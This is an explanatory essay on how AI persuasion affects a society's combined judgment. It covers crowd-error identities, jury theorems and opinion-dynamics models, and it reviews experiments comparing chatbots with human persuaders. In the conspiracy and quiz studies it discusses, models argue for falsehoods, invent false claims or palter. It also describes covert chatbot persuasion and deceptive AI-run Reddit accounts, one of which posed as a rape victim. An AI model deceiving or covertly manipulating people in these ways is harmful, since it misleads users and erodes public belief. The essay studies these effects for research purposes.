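# AI persuasion and a society's ability to combine beliefs

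## What it means for a society to combine beliefs

A society combines beliefs when its members pool the information scattered among them into a shared judgment. They can do this by talking, by voting, or by having someone average their estimates. Juries and forecasting panels are set up to do this. Public opinion also forms this way, though more loosely, as when people in a country come to a shared view on whether a vaccine is safe or whether crime is rising.

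AI persuasion is any shift in people's beliefs or attitudes that comes from what an AI system tells them. Researchers usually measure it one person at a time, by asking what each person thinks before and after a conversation with a chatbot. These measurements alone don't show how a group's combined judgment changes. Shifting a thousand people by five points each moves their average by five points if the shifts are all in the same direction, but barely moves it if the directions are random. The tools for working out how individual shifts affect a group come from statistics, voting theory and sociology. They are much older than chatbots, and most require little more than arithmetic.

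### Why averaging works

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Ann answers 80, Bob 100 and Cy 150. The crowd's estimate is their average, 110, which is off by 10. That is more accurate than Ann, who is off by 20, and Cy, who is off by 50, but less accurate than Bob, who happened to be exactly right.

Squaring the errors turns this into an exact law. The members' squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average 966.7. The variance of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from the crowd's own average of 110, is 866.7. The crowd's squared error is 10² = 100, and:

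crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

100 = 966.7 − 866.7

The proof is short. Each person's error is the crowd's error plus that person's distance from the crowd's average. Squaring that sum and averaging it over everyone eliminates the cross term, because distances from an average add up to zero. Hong, Lamberson and Page (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, call the identity the diversity prediction theorem and apply it to groups that include both human forecasts and an AI's.

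More disagreement doesn't always make a crowd more accurate, even though the identity subtracts the variance. If Cy's estimate changes from 150 to 180, the variance more than doubles, to 1,866.7, but the average individual squared error rises by even more, to 2,266.7. The crowd's average is now 120, and its squared error rises to 400. As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, the identity guarantees only that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average of its members' squared errors. It holds for any set of numbers, including the guesses of people who know nothing.

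Concluding that a crowd's average will be close to the truth requires assumptions about where people's errors come from. Suppose each estimate is the truth, plus a bias that everyone shares, plus an independent personal error. Averaging tends to cancel the personal errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it leaves the shared bias. In his lecture slides, Page, who co-wrote the work on hybrid groups, gives a formula in which the crowd's expected squared error is the squared bias, plus the variance divided by the number of people, plus a term for how much people's errors move together. That last term is zero when the errors are independent.

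Suppose the personal errors have a standard deviation of 20, and so a variance of 400. With no bias, the average of a hundred people's estimates has an expected squared error of 4, a typical miss of about 2. If everyone also has a bias of 10, perhaps because they all read the same misleading article, the expected squared error rises to 100 + 4 = 104. Adding another 9,900 people only lowers it to 100.04, because the average settles very close to a number that is 10 too high.

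The standard statistical account of crowd wisdom assumes that people's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and that people are right on average (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*). Real crowds often fail the second condition. Their numerical guesses tend to cluster at low values, with a few enormous ones. Almaatouq and colleagues find that giving some members of such crowds more influence than others can improve the result. An AI system that many people consult could plausibly introduce a shared bias or correct one they already have.

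### Majority votes

When a group chooses between two answers, the counterpart of averaging is the majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version which assumes that one of the answers is correct, that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether any other is. Under those assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches one.

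If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, all three voters in a group of three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

If independent voters are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right only about 25% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2%. Near 50%, a small change in each voter's accuracy causes a much larger change in the accuracy of a large group's majority. If a persuasive source lowered the accuracy of 101 independent voters from 55% to 45% each, their majority's accuracy would fall from about 84% to about 16%.

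Hardly anyone now thinks the theorem's near-certainty applies to real electorates. Voters who never speak to each other still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, so their votes are correlated even in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the claim that large crowds are infallible but keeps the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better. It also points out that discussion has opposing effects on a group's accuracy, because it gives voters more in common but usually makes each of them better informed.

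### Talk as repeated averaging

The standard simple model of discussion takes its name from the statistician Morris DeGroot. In DeGroot averaging, each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs they hear:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's belief after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change.

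Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, work through a three-person network, applied here to Ann, Bob and Cy. Ann splits her attention equally between Bob and Cy, Bob listens only to Ann, and Cy listens only to Bob. Nobody gives any weight to their own current view, which is unrealistic but simplifies the arithmetic. They start from 80, 100 and 150. After one round Ann holds 125, Bob 80 and Cy 100; after two, they hold 90, 125 and 80. The swings shrink, and by the sixth round they hold 105, 96.25 and 107.5. All three eventually converge on 102.

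That number is a weighted average of their starting beliefs: 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 102. A person's influence is the weight their starting belief has in the final consensus, so Ann and Bob each have an influence of 2/5 and Cy has 1/5. Influence depends on who listens to a person and how influential those listeners are. Only Bob listens to Ann, and he gives her all of his attention, so her influence equals his. Only Ann listens to Cy, and she gives him half of her attention, so his influence is half of hers.

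The rule does not always produce agreement. If two people adopt each other's view every round, they swap beliefs for ever. Consensus is certain when attention links everyone to everyone else, directly or through others, and the pattern of links does not make beliefs cycle as they do for this pair. Consensus is also possible without such links. If everybody listens only to one person, for example, they all end up with that person's starting belief. People in the model are also naive, because they count a rumour twice if it reaches them through two friends. Even so, Golub and Jackson prove that a large society of such people can reach the truth, provided that even the most influential person's share of the influence shrinks towards zero as the society grows.

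In the example, talking brought the crowd from 110 to 102, closer to the truth, but only by luck. If Ann had started with 150 and Cy with 80, the same network would have settled on 0.4 × 150 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 116, further from the truth than the plain average. If the three are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the variance of the consensus is proportional to the sum of the squared influences, which is 0.36, against 0.33 for equal influence. On average, then, this network makes the crowd slightly less accurate. Razaq and Altafini (2025) give the general condition in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*. When errors are independent, the crowd is most accurate if each person's influence is inversely proportional to the variance of their errors, and discussion helps if actual influence is close enough to that.

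People do not usually talk themselves into complete agreement. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed a rule that allows for this, here called anchored averaging, in which each person also keeps a fixed weight on their original opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The anchor weight λ is the share of each updated opinion that comes from the person's original opinion. At λ = 0 the rule is DeGroot averaging, and at λ = 1 opinions never change. With λ = ½ and the original starting estimates, Ann, Bob and Cy settle at 95.4, 97.7 and 123.8. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 70 to about 28, and further discussion doesn't narrow it.

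| | Ann, Bob, Cy | Crowd average | Crowd's squared error | Average individual squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 80, 100, 150 | 110 | 100 | 966.7 | 866.7 |
| Anchored averaging, λ = ½ | 95.4, 97.7, 123.8 | 105.6 | 31.8 | 198.4 | 166.6 |
| DeGroot averaging | 102, 102, 102 | 102 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| DeGroot averaging, Ann and Cy's estimates swapped | 116, 116, 116 | 116 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

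Friedkin and Johnsen were after a quarrel in sociology, between those who studied how groups conform and those who studied why they stay in conflict. Their answer was that one process of influence can produce both. There is a second way to understand the anchor. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) treats the original opinion as private and fixed, and the moving one as what a person expresses in public. If that is right, an experiment that asks people to state their view after talking to an AI may partly record a change in what they are willing to state. (The symbols vary between papers: in that survey λ measures openness to others, the reverse of its meaning here, and Razaq and Altafini write the anchor weight as θ.)

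In the last row of the table, the swap raised the crowd's squared error from 100 to 256 but reduced its members' average squared error from 966.7 to 256. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) shows that this follows from the crowd-error identity, by which the change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in variance. Whenever people's estimates grow more alike, average individual error therefore falls more, or rises less, than the crowd's error.

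A reanalysis of six published experiments covered 2,236 trials in which a group made estimates, communicated and revised them. In 90% of the trials, the group's estimates moved closer together. In open discussion, and in numerical exchanges where the same number of people saw each person's estimate, people who revised were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's average became less accurate. When a few people were at the centre of the exchange and the group's average became less accurate, people who revised were no more likely to improve than to get worse. An experiment can therefore show that an AI makes each of its users more accurate even though it makes them less accurate as a crowd.

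### Agreement, division and accuracy

People who worry about AI's effect on public opinion often fail to distinguish consensus, polarization and crowd accuracy. Consensus means everyone ends up with the same belief, true or false. Polarization is how far apart the opinions of groups within a population are. Crowd accuracy is how close the population's combined estimate is to the truth.

Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Opinion dynamics*, that measures of consensus typically ignore whether the shared opinion is moderate or extreme. They also list several competing definitions of polarization, including how widely opinions are spread, how far they separate into two peaks, and how well a person's view on one issue predicts their view on another. Researchers broadly agree that polarization is greatest when two equal camps sit at opposite ends of the scale and least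 when everyone agrees.

Let the truth be 100 again. Half of a population believes 60 and the other half believes 140. Everyone is off by 40, but the crowd's average is exactly right. If the two camps drift apart to 20 and 180, polarization doubles and the average stays the same. Now suppose a persuasive source brings everyone to 130. Each person is then off by only 30, which is closer to the truth than before. Judged by polarization alone, the source would look like a great success, even though it moved the crowd's average from exactly right to 30 too high.

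Although the average of a divided crowd is accurate, nobody in the crowd believes it, so someone has to collect the estimates and calculate it. If 51% of the population is in the low camp and the decision goes by majority or by the middle estimate, the result is the low camp's estimate of 60. A forecaster can therefore make good use of such a crowd, but a legislature that answers to the 51% may not be able to.

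A belief can also be accurate only if there is a fact for it to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems, which apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect by a standard outside the procedure. There is such a standard for how many people a flood displaced, but philosophers disagree about whether there is one for whether the state should tax inheritance more heavily.

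Many persuasion experiments use the second sort of question. Researchers measure how strongly participants agree with a policy before and after an AI argues for or against it. The results show how far an AI can move people, and they can be used in models of consensus and polarization. On their own, they cannot show whether a crowd has become more or less accurate. Researchers can partly address this by asking about the factual beliefs behind the attitude, such as how much revenue the tax would raise, and scoring the answers against the evidence.

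### Where AI enters

Hong and colleagues treat the AI as one more forecaster and add its estimate to the pool. Persuasion instead can change the estimates already in the pool, in several ways.

AI can most directly affect how a society combines beliefs through conversation. In DeGroot's model, people update their beliefs by averaging them with the beliefs of others. A chatbot that argues with someone adds another opinion to that average, and if it holds the same position whatever the person replies, its opinion never changes. People also ask chatbots for advice and adopt some or all of the answer. When one system advises millions of people, they can adopt the same mistakes and so share a bias even if they have never met.

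AI can also change the messages that people send each other, by drafting, summarizing or softening them. Ann's belief and the weight Bob gives her may stay the same, but the message Bob receives no longer quite matches what Ann thinks. Finally, accounts that pose as people add members to the network, and others give them the weight they would give a human. If one operator runs a thousand such accounts, a reader who averages over them counts a single opinion a thousand times.

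## How far AI moves one person's beliefs

AI's effect on a society's opinions depends on how far it shifts each person's view. In most experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side.

The reported effect is usually the difference between two groups' final ratings, not the change from a person's first rating to their second. A correction to Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* (2025) quotes Ben Tappin, a co-author of a large experiment on British political issues, explaining that his team compared the final ratings of people who had the persuasive conversation with those of people who didn't. The team used the earlier ratings only to make the comparison more precise, which Tappin describes as standard practice in persuasion research. If the first group ends at 56 and the second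 at 50, the effect is 6 points. Comparing the groups removes the effect of anything that would have moved both, such as a news story or answering the question twice.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with unusually persuasive people. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten UK policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes with either a human or one of several leading models, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

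| Persuader | Preparation and experience | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
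| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the ten proposals themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance. But when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Before that, the AI had written 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters had written about 54 words and taken about 95 seconds over each message.

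The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can fit into a conversation. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and at human speed about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were accurate. People who talked to the slowed AI also gave much lower ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but their ratings for feeling understood fell only about half as much.

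The slowdown is good evidence that speed and length caused the AI's lead, because the researchers imposed it at random. The evidence that the number of claims contributed is weaker, since slowing the AI changed its pace, length and number of claims at the same time. The number of claims also doesn't explain why the slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, to roughly 4.6 per conversation, and the slowed AI made more than twice as many. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why the number of claims would matter. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

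The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to larger donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that effects on attitudes can be uncorrelated with effects on behaviour, so a 13-point shift on a rating scale shouldn't be read as a forecast of what people will do.

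### Voters in three countries

The evidence suggests that opinions of presidential candidates are harder to change than opinions of policy proposals, at least in the United States, probably because people have often barely thought about the proposals. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025) randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants first explained their preferences in writing. The researchers gave these explanations to the chatbot, which then talked with each participant for about six minutes.

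Likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards Trump. Chatbots that agreed with people also strengthened their existing preferences.

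The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and found larger effects, up to ten points according to the technology site NoypiGeeks. Why American voters moved less is unclear. One plausible explanation is that they had already heard most of what could be said about Trump and Harris.

### How long the effect lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment on British political issues whose lead author was also Hackenburg, reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained one month later. It also found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model.

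In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in their contest between human and AI persuaders. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

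These figures suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small remainder fades slowly. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, a 12.9-point shift would fall to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, far below the measured 1.9 points. The comparison is loose, because the two follow-ups involved different people and different models. Still, treating the immediate effect as permanent in a model of public opinion will exaggerate the result of a single conversation several times over.

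### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All these participants had agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people who are using it for their own purposes. Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

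Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

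The two conditions differ in more than secrecy. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the hidden arguments could be made only after the user raised the subject and had to fit into a conversation about something else. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The effect of an argument made in the second week of the stealth condition had six weeks to fade, and the one-month follow-up above suggests that more than half of it would have disappeared by then.

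The stealth result therefore depends on both how often the subject came up and how much each mention mattered. If one user in ten had a single exchange as effective as the open conversation and the other nine never discussed the policy, the average effect would be about 0.036 standard deviations, close to what Kalla found. The average would be much the same if everyone had heard the arguments dozens of times and hardly responded, so the average alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. In the first case, hidden persuasion would be powerful on any subject that people constantly ask about, such as their health or what to buy, while in the second it would be weak on every subject.

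The experiment shows that an operator who slips political arguments into everyday chatbot use should expect to gain very little over two months, at least on a policy like this one. Multiplying laboratory effects by the number of chatbot users is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the effect on a population. The experiment is weaker evidence about people who deliberately ask a chatbot for political advice, since their situation is closer to the open condition.

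The chatbot argued against each person's own view, so it lowered support for the policy among its supporters and raised it among its opponents. In an evenly split population, even a very successful version would bring the two sides closer together without changing average support. But if a source pushed everyone in the same direction, a shift of even 1 percentage point could matter in a close election.

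### Why mass persuasion isn't visible

During 2026, several writers asked why the effects of AI persuasion weren't showing up. If a short conversation with an AI can move someone 13 points, and campaigns and governments can buy as many conversations as they like, the effects should show up somewhere.

Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the experiments measure the easy part of persuasion. In Simon's view, getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and changing views they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a useful but modest saving for a campaign,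 even though the conversations themselves cost almost nothing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that laboratory persuasion does not carry over to the real world. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations attracted much engagement from a real audience.

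The election result is weak evidence about how persuasive AI conversations are, because it involved AI-generated advertisements, while the experiments that found large effects tested dialogue. Polls also miss for many reasons, and they would already reflect any persuasion that happened before they were taken.

Text messages are a better test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of midterm campaigns that used chatbots to text with voters, holding thousands of conversations in a day. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If everyone who replied moved by the full 12.9 points, the average across all targeted voters would rise by 0.22 points, which is too small for any poll to detect. If only the engaged voters moved, it would rise by 0.02 to 0.04. The response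 rate supports Tadepalli's explanation that people in experiments have volunteered their attention and voters haven't. The laboratory estimates could still be right about the people who do listen.

Linch, of the research organization Forethought, gives more weight than Tadepalli does to the possibility that experiments understate what AI can do. OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's written arguments against those of people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose users invite others to change their minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran accounts based on the same model on the forum itself, and these reached the 98th percentile. The accounts lied freely, and one claimed to be a rape victim. Linch considers this test more realistic than a laboratory experiment, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow research ethics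 either. Linch still relies more on the lack of visible effects than on the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional. The Reddit result also fits Tadepalli's explanation fairly well, since the forum's users had sought out arguments.

Another reply is to look at the conversations people start with chatbots, rather than at campaign texts and fake accounts, because someone who asks a chatbot about an election is already paying attention. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) cites surveys that put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information at 8% to 40%, depending on the question. Neither figure measures how often people do this or how long they spend on it, and a model of repeated influence would need both.

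Those conversations are not much like the experiments, however. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same questions to their own accounts just before the midterms. Two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers leaned towards the user's own party, but only by 0.10 standard deviations of the slant in the answers. If chatbots aren't pushing the public in one direction, they won't cause a visible swing, however persuasive they might be when instructed to push.

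Opposing efforts can also hide real effects. Stafford expects that anyone an AI persuades during a campaign will also meet persuasion the other way, and that whatever led them to their original view will reassert itself. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots could each move thousands of people and leave the result unchanged. So the lack of visible mass persuasion is reasonable evidence that few people now have long, one-sided political conversations with AI, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if many did.

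### From an effect to an AI weight

The models of opinion in the previous section need a weight for each source. The AI weight, b, is the share of a person's updated opinion that comes from the AI. If the person starts at x and the AI argues for position a, the new opinion is:

x′ = (1 − b)x + ba, so b = (x′ − x) / (a − x)

If someone at 40 hears an AI argue for 100 and moves to 46, they have moved 6 of the 60 points between their starting position and the AI's, so b = 6/60 = 0.1.

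The table shows what the main results would mean for a person who starts at 40 and hears an argument for 100. The rows for Kalla convert standard deviations to points, assuming that one standard deviation is 30 points.

| Result | Shift, in points | Share of the 60-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, straight after one conversation | 12.9 | 0.22 |
| The same, five to ten months later | 1.9 | 0.03 |
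| Lin and colleagues, Trump voters and the pro-Harris chatbot | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| Kalla, one open conversation | 10.8 | 0.18 |
| Kalla, eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The weight a person gives the AI depends on where they started and what position they think the AI holds. A Trump voter who began at 10 on the Harris scale and moved 3.9 points would have given the chatbot a weight of 0.04, not 0.07. If the person who moved from 40 to 46 thought the AI was arguing for 80, the weight was 0.15. Each weight also applies to a specific period. The 0.02 in the last row covers eight weeks of ordinary use, and the 0.18 above it covers one conversation.

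Under averaging, people move further when they start further from the AI's position. With b = 0.1, someone at 10 moves 9 points towards 100 and someone at 70 moves 3. Results from Hackenburg and colleagues give this some support. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. Averaging would produce roughly that ratio if the two percentiles were at 30 and 70 on the scale. But people who already agree have less room to move, so the pattern would probably appear under other rules too.

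The same average effect can come from very different individual effects. Suppose sixty people each rate their support for a proposal at 40 out of 100. The average would rise to 46 if everyone moved up 6 points, or if six people moved to 100 and the rest didn't move. But if everyone above 50 then voted for the proposal, it would get no votes in the first case and six in the second.

The most important thing a single measurement leaves out is whether a second conversation would add to the first. Suppose the person also keeps an anchor weight λ on their original opinion, as in anchored averaging, and ignore everyone else they talk to. Then each conversation with the AI gives:

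x(t+1) = λx(0) + ba + (1 − λ − b)x(t)

Before the first conversation, the person's current opinion x(t) equals their original opinion x(0), so the two terms combine and the anchor weight λ cancels out. The person moves from 40 to 46 whatever λ is, so λ can be inferred only from later conversations.

| Anchor weight λ | After 1 conversation | After 2 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 51.4 | 79.1 |
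| 0.3 | 46 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

An experiment with one conversation would give the same result for all three people. But after ten conversations, the first person would be most of the way to the AI's position, while the third would have moved no further than after one. The AI weight might also change, falling as the arguments became familiar or rising as the person came to trust the source.

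A follow-up survey helps a little, because it measures how much of the first conversation's effect remains when the second begins. If 40% remains after a month, the person at 46 drifts back to 42.4, and a second conversation with b = 0.1 takes them to 48.2. If the second conversation comes after ten months and only 15% remains, they go from 40.9 to 46.8. These figures assume that the second conversation works as well as the first, which a survey after one conversation can't test. Kalla's participants had eight weeks in which the arguments could build up, but the number of arguments each person heard is unknown. A small total effect could therefore mean that effects don't accumulate or that there was little to accumulate. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one, several or many conversations on the same subject and measure their opinions after each. Hackenburg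 and colleagues list whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect as a question for future work.

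## Whether AI persuasion favours true beliefs

An AI weight measures how far people move towards an AI's position, whether or not that position is true. Suppose a crowd's average estimate is 10 too high and everyone gives an AI a weight of 0.2. The crowd ends up 8 too high if the AI argues for the true figure, and 12 too high if it argues for a figure 20 too high.

AI persuasion could favour the truth for two reasons. True claims might be easier to argue for, so that an AI promoting them would change people's beliefs more than an AI trying equally hard to promote falsehoods. Or AI systems might argue for true claims more often because their developers trained them to. The first advantage would remain even when a propagandist's chatbot argued for falsehoods, but the second would last only while the people who control the systems wanted it to.

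### The argument for a truth advantage

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that truth has an advantage in debate back to John Stuart Mill. Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows. People respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. True claims have more evidence behind them, and anyone defending a falsehood is more likely to contradict themselves or use reasoning that a listener can fault. Because AI lets both sides produce arguments with almost no effort, neither can win just by producing more of them, so the side with the better arguments comes out ahead.

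Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compare this argument with a rival one. Listeners may respond to anything that looks like a fact, because they can't check it during a conversation. An AI free to invent evidence would then be at least as persuasive as an honest one, since it could pick whatever claims sounded most convincing.

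There is good evidence that facts persuade people. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and discussed it with an AI. The model replied to the specific evidence each person had given, and their belief fell by about 20%. In the first of the paper's two experiments, belief had not risen again two months later, whereas the shifts in political attitudes described earlier had mostly faded within one month.

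The same researchers then removed features of these conversations one at a time in *Just the Facts* (2026). The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was about as large when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds (9.1 points) and when the AI was told only to inform them (11.6). When the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points. In both studies, though, the AI argued only against conspiracy theories. The results show that evidence persuades people, but they don't show whether false evidence would also persuade them.

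### Arguing for and against conspiracies

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI persuasion favours true beliefs in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned an AI that argued for or against it. In three of the experiments, the AI had permission to lie. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

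| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When the models could lie, arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage on average. Lying more didn't make the models more persuasive either, since Gemini had more than twice Claude's share of false claims and raised belief by less. Drastic changes of mind were more common when the models argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the arguments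 for the theories as stronger and more informative.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its effect on belief when promoting conspiracies by more than 60% and left its debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't do so and often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, belief rose by about 7.6 points, 64% of the earlier effect. On Costello and colleagues' figures, the conversations in which the model changed sides, which they emphasize, account for only about 3 of the 7 points lost, and weaker arguments account for the other 4.

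The remaining 7.6 points are a problem for controlling AI persuasion through fact-checking. A model can mislead by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out context, which is known as paltering. Even without the accuracy instruction, the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation.

Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory were told that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Few people misled outside an experiment will be corrected so promptly and thoroughly. The correction also makes it impossible to tell how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

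The fourth experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%. As a result, belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case in favour. A developer can evidently make a capable model very hard to use for promoting these theories, though the default safeguards on Claude, Grok and Gemini did not achieve this.

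### Right and wrong answers

Quiz questions are a cleaner test because the right answer is known. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to steer the others towards the right or the wrong option.

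| Persuader | Correct answers when steered right | Correct answers when steered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 points when it argued for right ones. But there were more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct. Claude corrected a net 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and overturned a net 22% of those that would have been right, so its persuasion seems to have substantially favoured the truth.

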